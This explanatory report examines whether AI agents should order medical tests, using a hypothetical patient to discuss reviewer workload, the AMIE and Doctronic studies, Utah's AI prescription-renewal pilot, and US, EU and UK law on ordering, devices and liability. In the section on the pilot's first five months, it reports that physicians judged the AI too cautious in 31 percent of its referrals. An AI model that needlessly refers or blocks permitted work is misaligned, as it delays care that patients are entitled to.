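Higher volume can make reviewers less careful. A reviewer with 20 hours can spend 72 seconds on each of 1,000 orders, but only 24 seconds on each of 3,000. If the reviewer then catches 40 percent of errors instead of 60 percent, tripling the volume lets through 4.5 times as many wrong orders.

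Sending reviewers only the orders above a risk threshold might stop as many errors with less work. Suppose the software sends the riskiest fifth of the 3,000 orders, and this fifth contains half of the 90 errors. With more time for each order, the reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors they see. They stop 36 errors, so 54 get through, the same as when tired reviewers look at everything. But if the risk rating is no better than chance, the reviewers see only 18 of the errors, and about 76 get through.

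Later review of 100 out of 1,000 orders would directly correct very few errors. If 3 percent of orders are wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in their sample, they would find about two, possibly after the blood draw. The review is mainly useful for showing that the system has a problem. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.6)¹⁰⁰, or 84 percent, and the clinic can then look for similar errors.

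Reviewers also reject some correct orders. If they reject 2 percent of the 970 correct ones, about 19 patients miss a test they need or get it late. That is more than the 12 wrong orders they let through in the first row of the table.

### When is approval worth the delay?

Many people consider approval indispensable, with good reason. Even Biro's physicians stopped a third of the faulty drafts, and Chanda's corrected far more answers than they spoiled. A clinician may also know things that aren't in the record, for example that Mrs. Dunn's kidney specialist plans to test her potassium this week. Approval matters most for a new system, because one software fault can produce the same wrong order for hundreds of patients before a later review finds it.

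Critics reply that approval is often a formality. A physician who spends 24 seconds on an order adds delay and may be blamed for an error that the screen didn't show, although legal responsibility is a separate question. Critics can also cite three randomized trials, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which physicians who used AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These trials are weaker evidence about clinics, because the physicians worked from case descriptions and knew nothing else about the patients.

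The critics have the stronger argument about routine monitoring. Mrs. Dunn's blood draw carries little risk, and a week's wait for approval could be dangerous, so a fixed protocol with later review is better for her test than prior approval. Approval is more useful for scans and invasive tests, where a mistake does more harm and each reviewer has fewer orders to check.

Approval could also help with decisions not to test, which wouldn't normally enter the queue. For example, if a misfiled result from Mrs. Dunn's husband closes her testing task, the physician sees no order. The clinic could require a physician to confirm any such closure on a screen that shows the matching laboratory result from the EHR. For Mrs. Dunn, the screen would show no result, and the physician could order the test.

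## What has been shown with real patients?

No published study appears to have followed real patients whose AI system both kept their records between visits and ordered their tests. Studies of narrower systems suggest that a closely supervised chatbot can interview clinic patients without obvious harm, and that physicians accept most of the prescription renewals an AI system proposes. None of these studies shows that the AI made patients healthier.

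| System and setting | What it knows about the patient | What it does about tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, Boston clinic | One chat before one appointment | Writes a plan that neither the patient nor the clinician sees | The clinic's staff |
| Doctronic, urgent care by video | One chat before one visit | Proposes tests in a note | A clinician |
| K Health, urgent care by video | One chat, plus data from the EHR | Suggests laboratory tests | A clinician |
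| Doctronic, refills in Utah | The patient's answers and pharmacy records | Refers the patient to a physician if a test is needed | A physician at first, then the AI |
| Nolla, acne treatment in Utah | Photographs of the face and the patient's answers | Nothing | A physician at first, then the AI |

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Between April and November 2025, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested AMIE with patients who had booked urgent visits at a large primary care practice. The results appeared in March 2026 as a preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, and in *The Lancet* that October. Each patient chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary. Every patient used AMIE, so the study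 had no comparison group.

The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study. Of the 140 patients who agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat and 100 finished. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's rules, and five because the system failed. Two turned out to be ineligible, one because of a pregnancy and the other because of a mental health concern. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the chart differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. Of the 100 who finished, 98 then saw their clinician.

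These 98 patients were easier to serve than many. Each had a single complaint, spoke English as their main language and used a computer instead of a phone. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed more time, partly because of their long medication lists. The study therefore offers the least evidence about people like Mrs. Dunn, who particularly need the system's memory to be accurate.

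AMIE had no connection to the clinic's EHR. It ran as a separate web application, and research staff emailed the transcripts to the clinicians. No patient had a second chat with AMIE, so the study did not test whether it could remember earlier ones. AMIE also placed no orders.

One of seven internal medicine physicians watched each chat live, with instructions to stop it if they saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked. No physician had to stop a chat. Afterward, the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes. The preprint mentions three remarks made in these conversations: one to rule out an emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. TechTarget, reporting on the *Lancet* version, lists one hallucination and five clinical clarifications, so the counting method apparently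 differed between the two versions.

The wrong date did little harm with a physician watching. In a persistent memory, the same mistake could leave an old operation listed as planned. No chat was stopped, which is encouraging, but 100 chats are too few to rule out rare, serious errors. The stop rules also didn't cover every ill effect. TechTarget reports that one clinician thought a patient had become more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility.

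Three physicians read the charts eight weeks after the visits to establish the final diagnoses. AMIE had listed the right diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases, among its first three in 73, and in its full list of up to seven in 88. It did slightly better in the 52 cases where no test had confirmed the diagnosis. Those cases are weaker evidence, because the final diagnosis was usually the clinician's judgment, and the clinician may have read AMIE's list before the visit.

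Other physicians rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans without being told which was which. They found no clear difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. But they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). The ratings covered tests, treatments and follow-up together, so we can't tell from them whether needless tests made AMIE's plans more expensive.

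In simulated visits with actors, three per case, specialists rated AMIE's plans above those of physicians on nearly every measure, but AMIE had no such lead with real patients. The two studies used different models and rating scales. The clinicians in Boston could also examine the patient and read the chart, which the physicians in the simulation could not. Many had AMIE's summary as well, so the study partly compared AMIE with clinicians who had its help. In 44 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they had been able to read AMIE's material before the visit, and in 57 percent of those 44 they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

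### Agreement with clinicians in urgent care

Doctronic, the company behind Utah's first prescription pilot, has published a larger study of its own chatbot. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with the AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note.

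A language model from OpenAI compared the two notes. It classified the main diagnosis as matching in 405 cases (81 percent) and the treatment plans as compatible in 496 (99.2 percent). The team's example of an incompatible plan is the AI recommending a much broader diagnostic workup than the clinician did.

These figures probably overstate how often the AI and an independent clinician would agree, because the clinicians received the AI's note before the visit and could use it. "Compatible" is also a loose standard. When the language model separately compared the paired notes, their average similarity was only 6.1 out of 10. All eight authors belong to Doctronic's research group, and two founded the company.

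One physician, who could tell which notes came from the AI, reviewed the cases in which the main diagnoses seemed to differ. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9, found that the diagnoses were the same in 36, and could not decide in 17. These total 97 cases, but 405 matches out of 500 leave only 95, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Even perfect agreement between the AI and clinicians would not show that patients got better, because both can make the same mistake. Suppose the clinicians were right in 90 of every 100 cases and the AI agreed with them in 81. The AI would be right in only 71 cases if it shared all 10 of their mistakes, but in 91 if it was right each time they were wrong. The same agreement rate could therefore come from an AI that is much worse than the clinicians or one that is slightly better.

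Following up with the patients could have settled some of this, but Doctronic had removed their identities, so no one could trace them. Many of the most common complaints, such as sinusitis, flu and bronchitis, also tend to clear up regardless of treatment. Mrs. Dunn's case is different because a plan that omitted her potassium test could look reasonable on the day and still lead to harm weeks later.

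A study of K Health's system at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, comes closer to combining records with tests. According to a summary by Hayat and colleagues, the system used patients' symptoms and EHR data to suggest prescriptions, referrals and laboratory tests in 461 urgent-care visits. Its recommendations matched the clinicians' in 56.8 percent of visits. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1 percent of visits and the clinicians' in 67.1 percent, so the low agreement did not indicate poor advice. The study was retrospective and covered a narrow range of complaints, and the AI combined conventional machine learning with fixed rules instead of relying on a language model.

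### Trials that measure what happens to patients

The best way to find out whether an AI system improves health is to randomly assign patients to care with or without it and follow them. Few such trials have tested AI that talks with patients. One tested a chatbot that interviewed people before they saw a specialist. According to the AMIE preprint, the chatbot made consultations more efficient and improved perceived coordination of care.

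Those results are useful for a busy clinic, but a shorter consultation could also leave a problem undiscovered, and neither measure would detect that. There appears to be no randomized trial that measures patients' health outcomes when an AI agent orders tests.

### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

Utah has the closest public precedent for medical AI that acts on its own. In October 2025, the state agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the agreement on January 6, 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

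Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* allows the AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

The list of about 190 drugs includes lisinopril. If Mrs. Dunn lived in Utah, a renewal would work like this:

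1. She proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose, then queries Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, changes in her health, her other drugs and supplements, and whether she has had the blood tests that the drug calls for.
4. If her answers fit the guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician.

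If Mrs. Dunn photographs an old 10 mg bottle, the query should find the 20 mg prescription, and her case should go to a physician. If she mentions ibuprofen, the interaction check should flag it. The question about blood tests is the closest the pilot comes to ordering tests. If a test is missing, the AI can refer her to a physician but can't order the test.

The original agreement did not require access to the patient's EHR. Without it, the AI may have to rely on Mrs. Dunn's own report that she had her potassium test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to make EHR access a condition of the pilot. A State of Utah presentation lists "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among the changes since the launch.

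Physician review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, afterward |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can move to phase 2. This is an improvement because 250 renewals made up mostly of contraceptives and allergy pills would reveal little about blood thinners, which are also on the list. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

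### The first five months

The state published the first results in May 2026, while physicians were still approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives these figures:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests |
| First physician agreed with the renewal | 91% of recommended renewals |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of recommended renewals |
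| AI passed the request to a physician | 28% of requests |
| Physician agreed that the request needed one | 69% of clinical referrals |
| Physician thought the AI was too cautious | 31% of clinical referrals |

The 91 percent figure is more informative than the 97 percent figure. A second physician apparently reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and nobody seems to have rechecked the renewals that the first accepted, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. Second opinions on contested cases alone are a poor way to establish the State of Utah presentation's claim that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

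In the other 9 percent, the first physician wanted more information before renewing the drug. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives confirmatory laboratory results as an example. So the AI can judge a renewal safe when a physician would want a test first. Mrs. Dunn could then get another 90 days of lisinopril without a potassium check.

At the same rate, the first physician would have questioned about 90 of 1,000 recommended renewals. In phase 3, a random monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent would include only about five to nine of those 90, and the patients might already have the drugs.

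The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. Like other clinicians who check an AI's work, they may have been inclined to accept its recommendations. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review. No findings from that review or later performance figures appear to have come out by the end of November 2026. Doctronic must give the state a written account of any harms and complaints within 30 days of the agreement's end, so more information should follow. The first term ended in October 2026, and the state describes any extension as a new decision in its FAQ.

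In an update about three months after the launch, included in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. It added that Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who develops a problem weeks after a renewal may not connect the two. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

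Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often physicians found it too cautious. This would spare some patients a delay, but the AI could also approve some cases that it now rightly refers, including those that need new laboratory work. The state has said it welcomes the caution for now.

### The dispute over suspending the pilot

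In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill needs a new clinical assessment, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. They offered to involve the board in later proposals and share the pilot's data with it. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

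The reply was a good reason not to suspend the pilot that week, but a weaker answer to the board's larger concern, because later phases remove the physician's check before each renewal. Officials said the AI would have to prove safe before each new phase. The pilot measures safety mainly by how often physicians agree with the AI, although the agreement behind it also calls for an annual review of clinical outcomes.

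The board's description of refills may also be idealized. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks Mrs. Dunn about side effects, other drugs and recent blood tests might do better than her clinic does now. Oskowitz has gone much further and called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's, which cites Politico. The pilot can't test either claim because it has no comparison group of patients who renew their prescriptions as usual.

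The American College of Physicians also objected that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. The argument is strong in Mrs. Dunn's case, where the renewal might be the only time in three months that anyone asks about her potassium. It is a reason to prefer an AI that can recognize an overdue test, though that ability helps little unless someone then orders the test. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) quotes John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, who worries that AI prescribing will lead to AI-ordered diagnostic tests.

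### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah has since authorized more pilots, including one by Legion Health for refills of psychiatric drugs. Of the three pilots that became public in October 2026, August AI's pilot for refills and Expect Fitness's pilot for exercise plans had not begun by October 8, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

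The third, Nolla Health's acne pilot, goes further than refilling prescriptions because no physician has already chosen the treatment. The AI assesses photographs of the face and other clinical data, then selects from preapproved creams and gels. The pilot excludes severe acne and must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but this is the company's own figure and, like Doctronic's, it measures agreement rather than patient outcomes.

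Published accounts of Nolla's review stages conflict. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily checks after the first 100 patients, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes weekly ones. The state says two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can move to the next stage only if the physicians agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and the AI never misses a case it should have blocked.

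The state has also set stricter reporting rules than those in Doctronic's original agreement. Companies must report a serious harm or a critical system failure within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to reviewing every case before treatment. Outside auditors will examine the AI's decisions and test its safeguards.

These rules suit acne treatment well, because patients can usually see when a cream has irritated their skin, and complain. They would work less well for laboratory tests. If an AI system failed to order Mrs. Dunn's potassium test, she might feel fine for weeks, and neither she nor the company would have anything to report.

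## Who may order a test, and who is responsible?

Under US law, a laboratory may run a test only if someone authorized by state law requests it, so an AI system almost certainly can't order a test in its own name. It can send an order that a clinician has authorized in advance, or help patients order their own tests where the state allows that. If an order goes wrong, the clinician named on it and the clinic are most likely to face a claim, though courts have barely begun to deal with AI agents. Separate laws cover payment, medical devices and professional licenses, and an arrangement that one of them permits may still violate another.

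### The authorized person

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) set federal standards for laboratories that test human samples. A laboratory must have a written or electronic request from an "authorized person", which eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* defines as an individual whom state law authorizes to order tests, receive results, or both. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Test request* (2023), the rule covers all but the simplest, "waived" tests, so it covers Mrs. Dunn's potassium test at an ordinary laboratory. A laboratory may accept a telephone request but must then seek written or electronic authorization within 30 days, so an AI voice agent can't avoid the rule by calling.

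States decide who may order tests, but the federal definition limits their choice to individuals, a word that US courts usually take to mean human beings. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held for this reason that an AI system can't be an inventor under patent law. No court appears to have decided whether an AI system can be authorized to order laboratory tests.

States vary in whom they authorize to order tests. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Ordering & Reporting Medical and Non-Medical Laboratory Tests*, Oregon generally limits requests to physicians, dentists and others whom the law authorizes to use the findings. New York's longer list, in the Wadsworth Center's *Persons Authorized to Order Tests and Receive Directly the Results* (2023), includes police officers, who may order alcohol and drug tests for traffic cases, and probation officers, who may order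 tests for banned substances. A state can therefore authorize people with no medical training for a narrow purpose. It could authorize AI just as narrowly, but the word "individual" in the federal rules would still be an obstacle.

### What Medicare pays for

At 68, Mrs. Dunn probably has Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. Under eCFR's *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*, Medicare pays for a test only if the clinician who orders it is treating her and uses the result in her care. The clinician must also document in her record why she needs the test. The rule also covers nurse practitioners, physician assistants and several other professions, but not software.

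During the COVID-19 emergency, Medicare covered one coronavirus test without an order, and audiologists may perform some hearing tests once a year without one. Medicare could make a similar exception for low-risk monitoring by AI, but the existing exceptions apply to particular tests or professions and don't grant a general power to choose tests.

The physician doesn't have to send the order personally. According to *Physician's Orders for Diagnostic Laboratory Tests*, guidance from the Medicare claims processor Noridian, the order form for most laboratory tests needs no signature, but the physician must document and sign the intention to test in the medical record. If Mrs. Dunn's physician signs a note on March 2 that asks for potassium and creatinine within four weeks, software could send the request on March 23 without further approval, because the physician has ordered the tests and the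 software only chooses the day. If the software added a urine test on its own, no signed note would support it, and Medicare could refuse to pay.

### Standing orders

A standing order is a clinician's written instruction that lets others order specified tests when set conditions apply. It is the best legal fit for the fixed protocols described earlier. CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees laboratories, tells its inspectors that a laboratory's written policies should define which tests standing orders may cover and how often someone must reconfirm the orders. Federal rules also recognize reflex testing, in which the result of one test triggers another. This is another precedent, though someone has already ordered the first test.

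Most state rules on standing orders are written for nurses or other staff to carry out, and few address software. A clinic would need legal advice before relying on a standing order to let software order tests. Its position is stronger when the order is narrow, such as "Repeat potassium once within four weeks of a dose increase", because the software then has little to decide. "Order any test the assistant considers useful" would hand the software the clinical judgment that the law reserves for the clinician, so a standing order can't support the highest level of autonomy.

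CMS also suggests that laboratories issue passwords to confirm that an authorized person is ordering. If a clinic gives the agent the physician's own password, neither the laboratory nor a later investigator can tell whether the physician or the agent placed an order. Giving the agent a separate login, tied to the protocol and the responsible physician, avoids this.

### Patients who order their own tests

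Many US states let people order at least some laboratory tests without a clinician, and Arizona has allowed it for any test since 2015. In these states the patient is the authorized person. An AI assistant could explain the choices, fill in the form and leave her to submit it. It is less clear that a patient could give the software general permission to order whatever tests it selects, because the software would be making the decision that state law gives to her.

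This route would serve Mrs. Dunn poorly. Medicare wouldn't pay, and a high potassium result might reach only her, with no clinician responsible for acting on it. In states that restrict direct ordering, consumer testing companies commonly have a network of physicians approve requests. The order then carries a physician's name, but the patient still needs to know whether that physician will deal with the result.

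The law restricts reading test results less than it restricts ordering tests. Federal rules once limited whom a laboratory could give results to. CMS's *Survey and Cert Letter 14-11* explains a change that gave patients direct access and overrode contrary state laws. Mrs. Dunn can therefore obtain her results and share them with an assistant that has no authority to order the test.

### When the software is a medical device

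The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software that supports clinicians' decisions, as long as it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's potassium result or a clinical guideline.
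3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It is guidance, so it doesn't bind companies or courts. The table applies it to Mrs. Dunn's assistant. The first three rows follow the guidance's examples closely, and the last three involve more interpretation.

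| What the assistant does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Reminds her physician that a potassium test is due | Not a device, like the FDA's example of a reminder to order HbA1c |
| Warns her physician about a duplicate order or a drug interaction | Not a device |
| Gives her physician a ranked list of tests, with reasons | Not a device |
| Raises an alarm about a life-threatening potassium level | Probably a device, like software that detects sepsis |
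| Tells Mrs. Dunn herself which test she needs | A device, though the FDA doesn't enforce its rules against some low-risk products |
| Chooses a test and orders it without approval | Probably a device, because no professional reviews a recommendation |

Small differences in what software does can change whether the device rules apply. The guidance leaves software outside those rules if it flags low potassium when a physician prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. But an alarm that calls for immediate action leaves no time for independent review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation on the guidance, explains that urgency still counts under the fourth condition, although the agency has removed it from the third.

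The 2026 version is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will decide that only one option is appropriate. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the new version keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

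The FDA treats advice to clinicians more lightly because a professional can check it and reject it. A patient usually lacks the knowledge to do so, and software that acts directly gives nobody the chance to intervene. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on clinicians noticing mistakes. They often miss them, as in Biro's simulation, so advisory software may be riskier than its legal status suggests.

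Persistent memory complicates the classification because the law also excludes some software that only stores or displays health records from the definition of a medical device. One product can therefore contain both device and non-device functions. A review of only the ordering function would miss errors that come from the memory. The FDA has a separate policy for products with several functions, and a developer should use it to show how a wrong or missing entry in the memory changes the orders.

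If the software is a device, the company usually needs FDA authorization before selling it. That authorization would not make the software an authorized person under CLIA or a treating clinician under Medicare, so the company could still need a physician's name on every order.

### Federal programs and bills

The FDA announced the TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) in December 2025, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door* reports. It accompanies ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for managing chronic conditions. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a manufacturer may ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements when ACCESS participants use its device. These can include requirements for authorization before marketing, informed consent and ethics review. In return, the FDA expects manufacturers to collect data on performance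 and eventually apply for authorization.

TEMPO covers diabetes and chronic kidney disease, so an assistant for patients like Mrs. Dunn might qualify. But the device must support treatment that a clinician supervises and must not present a potential for serious risk. An assistant that could overlook a dangerous potassium level might not meet the second requirement. The FDA expects to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It began asking candidates for more information in March 2026, and its page listed no participants that July.

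ADVOCATE, a research program of the federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, aims to develop AI agents that care for people with heart disease and to take the agents through FDA authorization. It also calls for a separate AI system to supervise them. The Spokesman-Review reports more than $50 million in planned awards for what appears to be this program. ADVOCATE could produce valuable evidence, but it does not give any AI system permission to order tests for the public.

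A bill in the House of Representatives, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. Both the state and the FDA would have to authorize the system. The bill went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025 and doesn't appear to have advanced. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. It would cover only prescriptions and leave the laboratory rules unchanged.

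The Cicero Institute, a think tank, is promoting a model bill that would let states set up pilots like Utah's. The Spokesman-Review reports that the institute's backer, Joe Lonsdale, is also a main funder of Certuma, a company that wants to build the first independent AI physician with FDA approval. Legislators should know about this financial interest, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

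### What a state can suspend

State law controls who may practice medicine, so a state can relax its own licensing rules for a trial. Utah does this through an agreement with one company about one product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy grants the agreement, but the head of the agency that regulates the profession must also sign it. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the office may grant up to two extensions of 12 months each. The office can also end an agreement at any time.

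Such an agreement can't suspend federal law, so the company still has to comply with the FDA's device rules and HIPAA. A similar pilot for laboratory tests would also have to comply with CLIA and Medicare's payment rules. A Utah agreement doesn't authorize the company to treat patients in other states or remove patients' right to sue.

Utah's method also shows how such a pilot could work within CLIA. Every prescription goes out under the license and national identification number of a physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol for the AI. A pilot for laboratory tests could use the same arrangement, with a named physician as the authorized person, much like a standing order. But the physician may never have seen Mrs. Dunn's case, which would be hard to reconcile with Medicare's requirement that the treating clinician order the test and use the result.

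Other states could try something similar. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas among the states with programs for testing products under relaxed rules, and predicts disputes there over who oversees clinical AI. Federal policy adds uncertainty. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that an executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national priorities. The order doesn't remove states' authority over medical practice. Utah's permissive approach seems an unlikely target, though its reporting requirements could conflict with later federal standards.

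### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no general exclusion like the American one for software that advises clinicians. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions normally belongs to class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A program that recommends a potassium test to Mrs. Dunn's physician could therefore need outside assessment in Europe but not in the United States. The European Commission proposed looser rules for medical software in December 2025, but the rules cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree.

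The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Developers must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The Act doesn't require a clinician to approve every order. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027, for separately listed uses such as emergency triage. The device rules apply in the meantime.

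In Great Britain, older device regulations still place much medical software in the lowest risk class, which lets manufacturers declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has proposed moving more of it into classes that need outside assessment. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare, whose recommendations are expected in 2026.

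The National Health Service (NHS) in England has safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organizations that use it. Both require a record of hazards and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. An NHS clinic that connected an agent to its ordering system would therefore have to examine the risks in its own setting, even if the manufacturer had already done so for the product.

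In Europe, national laws and local rules govern who may order blood tests, but the rules are stricter for scans that use radiation. EU law requires a referral from a doctor, dentist or other entitled health professional, and British regulations require the referrer to be a registered health professional. An AI agent could therefore prepare a request for a CT scan but could not be the referrer.

### Who pays when an order goes wrong

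Suppose the memory wrongly lists Mrs. Dunn's ibuprofen as stopped, the system leaves her test until March 30, and she is hospitalized on March 28 with a dangerous heart rhythm. In a negligence claim, she would usually have to prove that someone who owed her a duty failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Causation can be difficult to prove because she would need evidence that an earlier test would have led to treatment in time.

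| Party | Possible claim | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| The physician who signed the order or protocol | Careless approval, a poor protocol or no follow-up | The screen showed no sign of the error |
| The clinic | Employees' negligence, or careless choice and monitoring of the system | It followed accepted practice and the developer's instructions |
| The developer | Defective design, or failure to warn of known errors | A clinician was responsible for the decision |

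Insurers pay only the claims a policy covers, and a malpractice policy written for a physician's own decisions may not clearly cover an order that software chose. Utah requires companies in its pilots to insure themselves or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers risks from AI. It also bars them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms. Sheppard Mullin suggests that this insurance coverage may influence how courts and regulators later assign responsibility, but considers the law unsettled.

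The physician named on an order is easy to identify and sue, but may not be the person who could have prevented the mistake. The physician can't inspect how the developer's software updates its memory, and the developer can't ensure that the clinic has someone on call when a result arrives. Liability would work better if each party were responsible for what it controls. Contracts may instead shift liability away from the party in control, since a developer with more bargaining power can require the clinic to cover its losses.

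Claims against developers face another obstacle in the United States, where courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" under product liability law. The Supreme Court also held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route to market, blocks many claims under state law. The more common 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with an existing device, generally gives no such protection.

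The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly settles who is responsible. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It also makes it easier for injured people to obtain evidence and, in technically complex cases, to prove a defect. This would help a patient who can't examine how an AI system handled her record.

### Should AI hold a license?

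Supporters of licensing point to the shortage of clinicians. The Spokesman-Review quotes Certuma's founder, Martin Varsavsky, as saying that half of US counties have no practicing cardiologist. Amy Gleason, a federal health adviser, compares the possible path for independent AI doctors to that of self-driving cars, which took decades to move from test tracks to city streets. A license could cover one task at first and expand as evidence accumulated.

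A better argument for licensing the AI service is that a license would identify the real decision-maker. Under a broad protocol, a physician's name appears on decisions that the physician may never have seen. The state could also attach conditions to the license, such as insurance, audits and a duty to report harm, and could suspend the service everywhere in the state at once.

Critics reply that a professional license assumes a person. A physician can testify and be deterred by the threat of losing their livelihood, while any penalty for software falls on its owner. Updates also change the software, so the version in use may differ from the one that passed the examination. One fault can affect every patient the software serves at once. A medical license covers a wide range of work, whereas the evidence for AI comes from narrow tasks.

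AI systems do well on licensing examinations but can do badly in conversation, so an examination alone is a poor basis for a license. The Spokesman-Review describes an Oxford study in which about 1,200 volunteers acted out medical scenarios with chatbots. The conversations led to the right condition only 34 percent of the time. The study used models that are now old, so the figure may be too low for current ones.

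The critics are right to object to a general license, but their objections are weaker against a permit for a company to run one defined service, with a fixed software version, a limited list of tests, and a clinician responsible for the results. The company would need to renew the permit after major updates. Congress or CMS would also have to change the federal ordering and payment rules before such a service could work without a clinician's name on the order.

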